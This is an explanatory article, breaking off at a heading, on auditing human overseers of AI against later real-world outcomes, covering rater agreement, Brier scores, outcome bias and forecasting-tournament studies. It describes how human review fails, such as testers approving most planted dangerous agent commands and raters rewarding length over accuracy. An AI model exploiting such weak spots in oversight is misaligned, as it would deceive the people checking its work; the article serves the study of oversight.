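# Using delayed real-world outcomes to audit the accuracy of human overseers

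## How a later outcome can test a human grader

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what AI systems produce and step in when something is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that many fields now regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. An *overseer* is a person whose verdict decides whether anyone accepts, uses or rewards an AI system's output. A *grader* is an overseer who gives the verdict as a score or rating.

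Overseers make mistakes, but usually nobody counts them because the overseer's verdict is the final judgment on the case. In some fields, people can check a verdict against a later fact. An event that a forecaster thought likely happens or doesn't, a biopsy shows whether the shadow on a scan was a tumour, and approved code either keeps working for six months or fails. Such a fact is an *outcome*, and a question with a known outcome is a *resolved question*. An *outcome audit* compares outcomes with the verdicts that people gave before they could know them.

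### Where human verdicts count

The most familiar verdict is an approval, as when a programmer reads and merges a change that an AI agent proposed, or a radiologist signs a report that software drafted. Developers also use verdicts to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat assistants, graders compare pairs of answers and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the graders' choices. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the graders share a bias towards confident prose, this training pushes the assistant to write more confidently, whether or not its answers are true.

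Developers also use human judgments to measure how good a finished system is. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts in each occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and AI models, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The benchmark's headline win rates are based on these rankings. *GDPval* also tested an automated grader against the experts. The grader agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

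Other researchers need a figure for overseer accuracy and, having none, assume one. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, asked how much human review 16 AI systems would need before a hospital could rely on them to audit patient records. In their model the system's confident answers go straight through and the rest go to a clinician, so that

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate).

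No clinician reviewed the cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would succeed 90% of the time and said that every result depended on this rate. They also calculated how far it could fall before each system missed a reliability target of 76%. It could fall to 66% for GPT-5.5 but only to 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so a rate of 88% would have overturned that system's result. Reviewers in such a scheme may well get the harder cases, which could lower their success rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-assistance programme, likewise assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI system flags. If they corrected 60%, 17 jurisdictions would reach the paper's target through AI-flagged review alone, and if they corrected all of them, 21 would.

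### Why agreement is not accuracy

Projects that do check their graders mostly check whether they agree with one another, which researchers call *inter-rater agreement*. Raw agreement overstates reliability because graders can agree by chance. Two graders who each approve 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. Kappa for these two graders is zero.

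Kappa corrects for chance agreement but cannot detect mistakes that graders share. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of such measures, notes that agreement demonstrates reliability, the consistency with which people apply a scheme, but does not establish validity. Agreement sets an upper limit on graders' average accuracy but guarantees very little accuracy. Suppose two graders each choose between two outputs, one of which really is better, and they agree on 71% of pairs. On the other 29%, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy could then be anywhere from 14.5%, if they are wrong whenever they agree, to 85.5%, if they are right whenever they agree.

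If the graders' errors were independent and they did better than chance, the same 71% would imply an accuracy of about 82%. But graders often share training and guidelines, and James warns that homogeneous groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases they share. An AI judge can share these biases too. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, includes simulations in which the humans and the model tend to make the same error.

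Even so, agreement often serves as the yardstick. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on cognitive biases in news articles, treats the agreement between its two annotators as the practical ceiling for the task. Kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.63 across categories. For negativity bias, one annotator marked 24 articles and the other 11. They seem to have applied different thresholds, and no later event will show which was right.

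### The steps of an outcome audit

Where a later event will settle the matter, the procedure is simple enough to write down.

1. Record each verdict before anyone knows the outcome, along with the information the overseer had.
2. Wait, for a period fixed in advance.
3. Score the output as right or wrong from the outcome alone. Whoever does this should not know the verdict.
4. Compare the verdicts with the scores, for rejected outputs as well as approved ones.
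5. Report the result against a baseline, such as what would have happened if the overseer had approved everything.

Audits go wrong most easily when someone makes choices after seeing the results. Chatrath and colleagues used half of their data to choose a rule for sending cases to review, then fixed the rule before looking at the other half. When they tuned rules to hit the target exactly on the first half, only 46% passed on the second. With a safety margin of five percentage points, 95% passed. Audits of human graders need the same care, because if an auditor picks the ten graders with the best records and reports those records as their accuracy, the figures will partly reflect luck.

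### Two kinds of error, and a baseline

An overseer's *false approval rate* is the share of wrong outputs they accept, and their *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs they refuse.

Take 1,000 AI answers, of which 800 are right. The overseer approves 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 120 | 840 |
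| Rejected | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The false approval rate is 60% and the false rejection rate is 10%. Of the 840 approved answers, 85.7% are right, compared with 80% without review. Half of the 160 rejections are mistaken. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much is lost by rejecting a right one.

This overseer judges 800 of the 1,000 answers correctly (720 approvals and 80 rejections), an accuracy of 80%. Someone who approved every answer without reading it would also be 80% accurate. The review therefore looks worthless if measured by overall accuracy, even though it removed 80 of the 200 wrong answers.

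These results also depend on the AI system's accuracy. If the system is right 95% of the time and the overseer's two error rates stay the same, 96.6% of approved answers are right, a gain of less than two points, and 83% of the answers the overseer rejects are also right. A more accurate system also gives an audit fewer errors to learn from. If an audit contains only 20 wrong outputs and the overseer accepted 12 of them, the measured false approval rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

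An overseer's approval rate doesn't measure their false approval rate, which is the share of dangerous actions they approve. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The users could be careless, but if 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect overseer would approve 97% too. To measure the false approval rate, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, so the false approval rate was 86.4%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

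The experimenters planted the dangerous commands and knew the answer from the start, so this was not strictly an outcome audit. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, far below the 80% or 90% success rates that the simulations assume for reviewers, though those reviewers have a different job.

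### Scoring a probability

Forecasters and many diagnosticians give a probability instead of a yes or no. The standard measure of how accurate these probabilities are is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

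Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's average score under this rule. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 over many such events. One who says 90% will average 0.25, the same as someone who always answers 50%.

A Brier score also needs a baseline. When events of some type happen one time in ten, a person who knows only that rate and always predicts 10% averages 0.09. A specialist who scores 0.12 on those events has done worse than that person, though 0.12 may look impressive next to the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

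### What a correlation means for a choice between two outputs

When an outcome comes in degrees, such as how well a research idea works once tried, auditors usually report the correlation, r, between the graders' scores and the outcomes. It is 0 when the scores carry no information about the ranking of normally distributed outcomes and 1 when scores and outcomes rise and fall together perfectly. Values in between are hard to interpret intuitively.

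A conversion helps. Draw two outputs at random and pick the one with the higher score. If scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution (the familiar bell curve, in two dimensions), the chance that the pick also has the better outcome is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

To see why, we can split the difference in outcome between the two outputs into a part that follows the difference in score, with weight r, and an independent part, with weight √(1 − r²). If we plot the difference in score on one axis and the independent part on the other, both in standard units, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The pick is correct when the differences in score and outcome have the same sign, and the directions in which that happens make up exactly this fraction of the circle.

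| Correlation r | Chance of picking the better output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| .07 | 52% |
| .20 | 56% |
| .40 | 63% |
| .71 | 75% |
| .90 | 86% |

A grader with a correlation of .07 therefore picks the better of two outputs only slightly more often than chance. A correlation of .40, which many social scientists would be pleased with, still means the wrong choice in more than a third of pairs. These figures are for random pairs, and graders do better the further apart the two outputs are.

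### The noise ceiling

Luck can lower the correlation between grades and outcomes even when the grader is accurate. The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation a perfect grader could reach given this luck.

Suppose half of a group of AI agents write software patches with a 60% chance of surviving a year without a bug, and the other half write patches with a 40% chance. A perfect grader knows each patch's chance and scores it accordingly, but what happens to any one patch is still mostly luck. The true chances have a variance of 0.01 and the outcomes, each a 1 or a 0, have a variance of 0.25, so the perfect grader's correlation with the outcomes is √(0.01/0.25) = .20. When a stronger patch is compared with a weaker one, the stronger does better 36% of the time, the weaker does better 16% of the time, and otherwise they tie. A grader who scored r = .10 in this audit would therefore have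 half the correlation of a perfect grader.

Averaging over many outputs raises the ceiling because the luck cancels out while the real differences between agents remain. If each agent writes 25 patches, and the auditor compares the grader's average score for an agent with the share of that agent's patches that survived, the ceiling rises to .71. With 100 patches per agent, it is .90.

A high correlation between averages shows that graders can tell good agents from bad ones, but it helps much less when an overseer has to approve or reject a single patch. In practice, nobody knows the true chances, so auditors have to estimate the ceiling, for instance from how closely one half of each agent's outcomes tracks the other half.

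### Why the verdict has to come first

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision as better or worse because its result is already known. This is a problem with asking graders now about decisions in old cases with known outcomes, although doing so would be much quicker than waiting for new outcomes.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, demonstrated outcome bias with 20 students. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The physician knew the same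 things in both versions, and the students were given the same information except for the outcome.

Baron and Hershey used monetary gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel to rule out the possibility that the students had inferred something from the death, such as that the surgeon was clumsy or that the physician had missed a warning sign. When a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, people rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from 30 to −30. They also gave a man who took the safe $200 a lower rating when they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

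Telling people to ignore the outcome may not help much. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven showed the bias anyway, and so did all four who believed they had kept outcomes out of their ratings. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, also found the bias.

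Knowing the outcome can bias experts too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

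This bias can make reviewers look reliable. In *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper describes a meeting where Cheney reported on pairs of reviewers who had independently judged the same malpractice claims. They agreed only slightly when the injury was temporary, and fairly well when it was permanent. This may be because a permanent injury inclines every reviewer to find fault. An auditor who looked only at agreement would have trusted the reviewers more on claims of permanent injury, where the outcome was probably influencing them more.

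A good decision can end badly, as decision analysts point out, so a single outcome usually can't test a grader. But Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes over a series of similar decisions are proper evidence about the underlying chances, just as repeated draws from an unfamiliar deck show how many of its cards are red. An outcome audit relies on outcomes only over many cases, and it uses verdicts that the graders gave before the outcomes could influence them.

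Even when verdicts are recorded early, the overseer's decision can determine whether an outcome is observed. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail will not find out whether that person would have come back for trial. Statisticians call the outcomes that are still observed *selective labels*. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a doctor suspects a clot, treats it, and so prevents the event that would have confirmed the suspicion.

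## Forecasting tournaments: ratings of reasoning against what happened

Forecasting tournaments come close to an ideal outcome audit. Forecasters record a probability before anyone can know the answer, and the organisers write down in advance what will count as a yes. A question about an election or a missile launch resolves regardless of what a forecaster predicted, so selective labels are not a problem. Many tournaments also ask for a *rationale*, the written reasoning behind the probability. If other people rate the rationales, an auditor can check whether highly rated rationales came with accurate forecasts.

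Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, ran this check on two sets of forecasts. People wrote all the rationales, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI-written reasoning.

### The raters and their task

The first set comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament (ACE), which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. A typical question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before January 2014. In the final season, the organisers showed some rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel platform, who rated each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5. The raters had already forecast the same questions, so they knew the subject. They saw the text of each tip but not the probability attached to it. Karvetski and colleagues kept the yes-or-no questions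 and the rationales with at least ten words and three ratings, which left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales.

The rating scale referred to CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the tournament's training course. The C stands for comparison classes (looking up how often similar things have happened before), and other letters cover practices such as updating on new evidence and considering unlikely events. So the raters were grading technique. They weren't asked to guess which forecasts would prove right, and they might have judged accuracy better if they had been. But the checklist had some experimental support. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training on it made forecasters more accurate.

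### Scoring a forecast against the crowd

Some questions are much easier than others, so a raw Brier score mostly reflects which questions a person chose to answer. To correct for this, Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with what the crowd thought at that moment:

accuracy = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score.

The crowd's forecast was the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the question, each from a different person. Suppose the crowd says 40% and a forecaster says 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the crowd scores 0.16 and the forecaster 0.04, so the forecaster's accuracy is +0.12. If it does happen, the scores are 0.36 and 0.64, and the accuracy is −0.28. A forecaster who gives the same forecast as the crowd has an accuracy of zero, however good or bad the reasoning was.

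Luck has a large effect on this measure. Suppose the true chance in the example is 25%. The forecaster is then closer to the truth than the crowd and would average +0.02 over many such questions. But the score on any single question is either +0.12 or, one time in four, −0.28. A reader who correctly recognised the better reasoning would look wrong whenever the score was negative, so the noise ceiling is low for single forecasts.

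Luck matters less for a forecaster's average over a whole season than for a single forecast. For each question, Karvetski and colleagues averaged a person's daily Brier scores for as long as the question was open, compared the result with everyone else's on that question, and then averaged these comparisons over all the questions the person had answered. They included only people with at least ten usable rationales. This measure rewards people who update well, unlike the measure for single forecasts, which uses only a person's first attempt.

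### How well the ratings held up

For single forecasts, the average rating of a rationale correlated with accuracy at r = .07. At that correlation, the forecast with the higher-rated rationale would be the more accurate of two roughly 52% of the time.

The ratings were much better at telling forecasters apart. Among the 141 people with at least ten rated rationales, the correlation between a person's average rating and their accuracy was .40, or about 63% on the same conversion. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .25 to .53. The observed correlation fell to .26 when Karvetski and colleagues also included people with only one rated rationale, as one would expect if averaging each person's ratings accounted for much of the stronger correlation.

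The raters also disagreed with one another a good deal. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, kappa averaged .24 and the correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged .33. It is tempting to blame this disagreement for the weak link with accuracy, but most of it disappears in the averages. Each rationale had about 11 ratings. When individual raters correlate at r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

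kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which comes to about .85 here. Perfectly reliable ratings would have raised the correlation with accuracy from .07 to only about .08. So the raters, taken together, were measuring something fairly consistently, and it had little to do with whether the forecast was any good.

By the same arithmetic, a single rater's scores would correlate with accuracy at only about .04, and an AI system's output rarely gets 11 raters.

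The ratings helped mainly to identify bad forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by average rating. Forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.10 on average, and those in the third-lowest by 0.05. Above that, accuracy did not rise detectably within the middle third or within the top third. An overseer would therefore have gained something by using the ratings to discard the worst rationales, but nothing measurable by using them to choose between a good rationale and an excellent one.

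The pattern for forecasters was similar but less certain, with only about 16 people in each group. Accuracy rose through the lower and middle groups and then seemed to dip among the highest-rated people, though none of these changes was statistically significant.

### What the raters rewarded

To find out what the raters were responding to, Karvetski and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o score every rationale from 0 to 2 on each of sixty patterns of reasoning. The patterns came from research on judgment and from the tournament's training. They include good habits, such as using statistics or citing facts, and bad ones, such as relying on gut feeling or looking only for evidence on one side.

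Raters tended to give longer rationales higher ratings, but length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at .62 with its average rating and at −.03 with its accuracy. Factual presentation correlated with ratings at .64. It was also associated with better forecasts, but raters gave it far more weight than its link to accuracy justified. It added little to the prediction of accuracy once the model included length and the other patterns.

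The raters marked down vague generalities and oversimplified arguments, both of which went with worse forecasts, but they misjudged how much each feature should count. Karvetski and colleagues fitted two regressions, one predicting ratings and the other accuracy, each using length and the 50 patterns common enough to include. Length had the largest weight in the ratings model and a slightly negative weight in the accuracy model. Extreme confidence, where a writer declares flatly that something will or won't happen, had the largest weight in the accuracy model, a negative one, and hardly any weight in the ratings model. Across all the predictors, the two sets of weights correlated at .06.

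So raters largely failed to penalize confident writers, although confidence was the best single warning sign of inaccuracy in the text. This is a problem for anyone who trains AI systems on human ratings, because a reward model fitted to these ratings would have learned mainly to favor longer and more factual-sounding answers. A simple statistical model given only the text patterns and the length could predict the raters' averages at r = .74, ten times the ratings' correlation with accuracy.

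Across the whole ACE sample, people who wrote longer rationales on average were somewhat more accurate (r = .24), even though longer rationales were no more likely to accompany good forecasts. Presumably people who put more effort into forecasting also write more. This may partly explain why the ratings were better at identifying accurate forecasters than accurate individual forecasts.

### Persuasive tips and useful tips

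The ACE raters could revise their own forecasts after reading a tip, so their revisions allow a more direct test of how a rationale affects its reader. In *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017) ran this test on 8,498 tips from the same forecasting project. For each tip, they recorded the average rating, how often readers changed their forecasts after reading it, and whether those changes made the forecasts more accurate.

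Highly rated tips changed more minds (r = .45), but a tip's rating had no relation to whether the changes were improvements (r = .01). Tips that changed more minds were hardly more likely to change them for the better (r = .06). Longer tips tended to get higher ratings (r = .59) and, less strongly, to change more minds (r = .24), but length had no relation to whether the changes were improvements (r = .02).

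The measure of benefit recorded only the direction of a change, and for many tips it relied on a single reader, so the .01 could understate a real relationship. Even so, on 500 tips with more than three revisions each, a model that used the tips' wording predicted benefit at .21. The tips that helped readers contained more adverbs and more words like "though" and "whereas", which contrast one consideration with another. Quotations, numbers and references to news articles earned higher ratings than their usefulness justified.

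This result is more worrying for oversight than the .07 because these readers acted on what they read. Highly rated rationales influenced them, but were no more likely than poorly rated ones to move them in the right direction.

### Software reading the same rationales

The rationales contain more information about whether a forecast will come true than the human raters found in them. Karvetski and colleagues combined the pattern scores into a single score, with weights fitted to 28,542 forecasts from the first three seasons, and applied it to the rationales that people had rated in the fourth. The combined score correlated with accuracy at .23 for single forecasts and .50 for forecasters, compared with .07 and .40 for the human ratings. The difference for single forecasts is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference for forecasters could be (p = .097).

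Researchers had tried this before with simpler tools. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues built a program that looked for words typical of comparison classes. They contrast two rationales about whether North Korea would launch a missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's state of mind, writing that he goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. The other noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Top forecasters wrote more like the second forecaster and did more to weigh opposing views against each other. But on the full ACE sample, word-based tools of this sort reached only .06 for single forecasts, compared with .19 for the scores from GPT-4o.

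The comparison put the human raters at a disadvantage. The software's weights came from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, whereas the raters had a checklist. Unlike the raters, GPT-4o also saw the probability, so it could judge whether the number fitted the argument, which was one of the most useful patterns. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it may have included the outcomes of these events. Karvetski and colleagues also designed the software score themselves, and their preregistered plan covered its comparison with older text-analysis tools but not with the raters.

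Even so, the .23 is useful as a rough benchmark for the raters' correlation of .07. Nobody could get near a perfect 1 on single forecasts, so comparing .07 with 1 makes the raters look worse than they were. Their correlation was about a third of what could be got from the same text.

### A second set of raters

The second set of forecasts, called Team Dynamics, comes from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on whether team discussion improves forecasts. The questions resolved in the summer of 2025, so GPT-4o could not have known the answers. Before any discussion, participants wrote rationales for their individual forecasts. Participants then rated these rationales from 1 to 5 for how much each one helped them update their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 42,809 rationales with at least three ratings each.

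Here the forecasters predicted quantities. Instead of a probability, they gave three values, which they thought the true figure had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, respectively. The scoring rule penalizes a miss according to its size and direction. If someone's 75% value is 100 and the true figure is 120, the penalty is 0.75 × 20 = 15. If the true figure is 80, the penalty is only 0.25 × 20 = 5, because the forecaster had said that a figure below 100 was likely. Karvetski and colleagues averaged the penalties and ranked everyone who had answered the same question.

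In this set, the ratings correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .33 for forecasters. The .19 is well above the .07 from ACE and slightly above the .16 for the software score, whose weights were carried over unchanged. The ratings also distinguished good forecasts from better ones, as accuracy kept rising in the top third. For forecasters, the software score still had the higher correlation, at .46.

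Several things changed at once that could explain why the raters did so much better on single forecasts, and Karvetski and colleagues don't settle which of them mattered. The scoring may have been less subject to luck, since a forecaster gets credit for a nearly correct quantity, while a sensible forecast of a yes-or-no event can score badly. The ACE tips had also been filtered, because according to Schwartz and colleagues the organisers showed only those that their writers had marked as possibly useful to others. The rated tips were on average more than twice as long as a typical ACE rationale. With many of the weakest rationales already gone, the raters would have had less difference in quality to detect.

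If either of these were the main reason, however, the software's correlation should also have risen, but it fell from .23 to .16. This is weak evidence, since some loss is normal when anyone applies weights from one tournament to another, but it does point towards the raters and what the organisers asked of them. The question "Did this help you update your forecast?" is about the answer, while "How well does this use the checklist?" is about form, so a rater could give full marks on the second to a rationale that had changed nobody's mind.

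The new raters' preferences were much like those of the ACE raters. The same two features were the strongest single predictors of a rating, though the square root of word count (.53) now came ahead of factual presentation (.43). A model of the ACE raters' preferences predicted the new ratings at .54, although the people, the questions and the wording of the scale were all different.

The .19 is also less reliable than the number of rationales suggests, because all 42,809 concern only 24 questions. When many people forecast the same question, one surprising result makes many similar arguments look bad together. ACE had fewer rated rationales, but they covered 87 questions.

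### Ratings compared with track records

An overseer deciding which forecaster to trust could skip the rationales and look at how accurate each forecaster was last time. In ACE, accuracy in one season correlated with accuracy in the next at about .70, which means that the more accurate of two forecasters in one season would also be the more accurate in the next about three times in four.

| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
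|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, ACE | .07 | .40 |
| Software score, ACE | .23 | .50 |
| Human ratings, Team Dynamics | .19 | .33 |
| Software score, Team Dynamics | .16 | .46 |
| Previous season's accuracy, ACE | .13 | .70 |

The .70 isn't strictly comparable with the figures above it, because here Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each forecaster's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, which favours regular participants. The average number of forecasts a person made per question, which can be counted without reading anything, correlated with this weighted score at .52, and the software score correlated with it at .55. Still, the gap between a track record and everything else is wide, and it agrees with earlier research that found forecasting skill to be fairly stable from year to year.

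For a single forecast, a track record helps much less (.13), again because so much depends on luck. An overseer who has to make a decision based on one forecast therefore has no good indicator of its accuracy, even if they read the reasoning. The track record is an excellent indicator for an overseer who deals with the same forecaster repeatedly.

Karvetski and colleagues also tried using the indicators to improve a group forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on a question and combined the best ten or twenty according to some indicator. Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy, or by their average score from the software, gave the clearest improvement. Choosing individual rationales by their scores did little, especially when the group forecast was a median, because most of the weak forecasts that such a filter would remove already have little effect on a median.

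### When an AI system does the forecasting

No known study has compared people's grades of AI-written rationales with what later happened. There is evidence on related questions, and reason to think that the cues people use to judge rationales will be less reliable when the writer is an AI.

Length is the clearest case. Schwartz and colleagues note that people have little incentive to write long comments, so a long one probably reflects some thoroughness. AI systems write at length more readily, so length is weak evidence of their effort. In a persuasion experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI and human advisers replied at about the same pace, but the typical AI message had 237 characters and the typical human one had 56. It is unclear whether readers adjust for this difference. Conversations with more messages were no more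 persuasive in the same experiment, but that result doesn't show how message length affects readers.

The closest thing to an outcome audit of people working with AI forecasts is an experiment by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Everyone could consult an AI assistant. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models available, with instructions to reason like a *superforecaster*, a term for the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that would not make forecasts.

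When Schoenegger and colleagues asked the flawed assistant the questions directly, its estimate for migrants was almost six times the true figure, and its estimate for AI papers published on a research website was more than four times too high. The good assistant was closer on all six questions but was still off by about half on two of them.

An overseer who was good at judging advice would have followed the good assistant and discounted the flawed one. In the main analysis, people with the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group and those with the flawed one had 28% less, a difference well within chance. Much of this result came from one confusing question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, which many people seem to have mistaken for a question about Bitcoin's price. The flawed assistant's tendency to guess high helped on that question. Without it, the reductions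 were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the flawed one. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, and they say the result needs repeating.

The results for individual questions are mixed too. On the migrants question, people with the flawed assistant did about as well as the control group, which suggests that they mostly didn't accept an estimate almost six times too large. On the roubles question, they did somewhat worse than the control group. On the number of commercial flights in operation, they had the smallest errors of any group, even though their assistant's estimate was 46% too high.

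In this experiment, a clearly worse adviser didn't produce clearly worse forecasts, perhaps because talking a question through with any capable model gets people to think about it for longer. That isn't enough to conclude that people can handle bad AI advice. The experiment didn't record whether a person accepted or rejected a particular AI forecast, so we can't calculate a false approval rate or judge how good the overrides were (an *override* is a human decision that goes against an AI system's recommendation). There were only six questions, and nobody rated the assistants' reasoning. The control group also had an AI assistant, so the experiment measured the benefit of assistance relative to a weaker model, not to working alone.

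### How AI forecasters now compare with people

In 2023, unlike now, a person checking an AI forecast could expect to be more accurate than the AI. Schoenegger and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 did significantly worse than the median of a human crowd, and not significantly better than giving every event a 50% chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet and compares them with superforecasters. An earlier update from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, sooner than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically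 indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions drawn automatically from data series, such as share prices, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. On the benchmark's other questions, which come from prediction markets and more often concern one-off events, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute uses statistics to adjust for the difference between the questions that people answered then and the ones that AI systems answer now, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single past moment. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection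 is fair. A separate problem is that forecasters are given the current market price on the market questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten the price they were shown. A high rank on these questions may therefore owe a lot to knowing when to use the market price as the forecast.

A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first objection, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. In *Tetlock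 Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to the public. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

If a skilled person and an AI system are equally accurate, a person who replaces the system's forecast with their own gains nothing on average. They gain only by overriding in the right cases, and the ratings suggest that reading the rationale is a poor way to find those cases, apart from the really bad ones. Averaging the two forecasts would be safer. If their errors were independent, the average would have half the expected squared error of either forecast, measured from the true probability. But people who have just read the system's argument are unlikely to make independent errors.

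A track record is easier to get for an AI system than for a person. ForecastBench can give a new entry a preliminary ranking about ten days after submission, once 225 of its questions have resolved, whereas the ACE forecasters needed a season. But the record applies only to the system that was tested, and companies change their systems often.

The material for the missing audit is already public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents the written reasoning of three AI forecasting systems beside forecasts from human experts, and tracks which questions have resolved. Researchers could ask people to rate the rationales for questions that are still open, then compare those ratings with the outcomes. If the raters also saw versions cut to the same length, the audit would show how much their approval depended on length.

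## AI research ideas scored before and after the research was done

Researchers have compared human grades with later results for AI-written research ideas, but not for AI-written forecasts. Experts scored a set of ideas before anyone had tried them, other researchers spent months carrying them out, and a new group of experts scored the results.

The ideas and the first scores come from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a paper by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. In their experiment, 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with text, each proposed a new way of prompting language models. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, such as reducing factual errors. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. The agent's top 49 ideas formed one set, and Si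 picked a second set of 49 by hand from the agent's output.

A language model put all the proposals into the same style to hide who had written them. Then 79 reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 on several measures, including novelty and expected effectiveness. The two sets of AI ideas scored 5.62 and 5.78 on novelty, clearly higher than the 4.86 for the human ideas. The AI ideas also scored slightly higher on expected effectiveness, but that difference could have been due to chance.

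### Trying the ideas out

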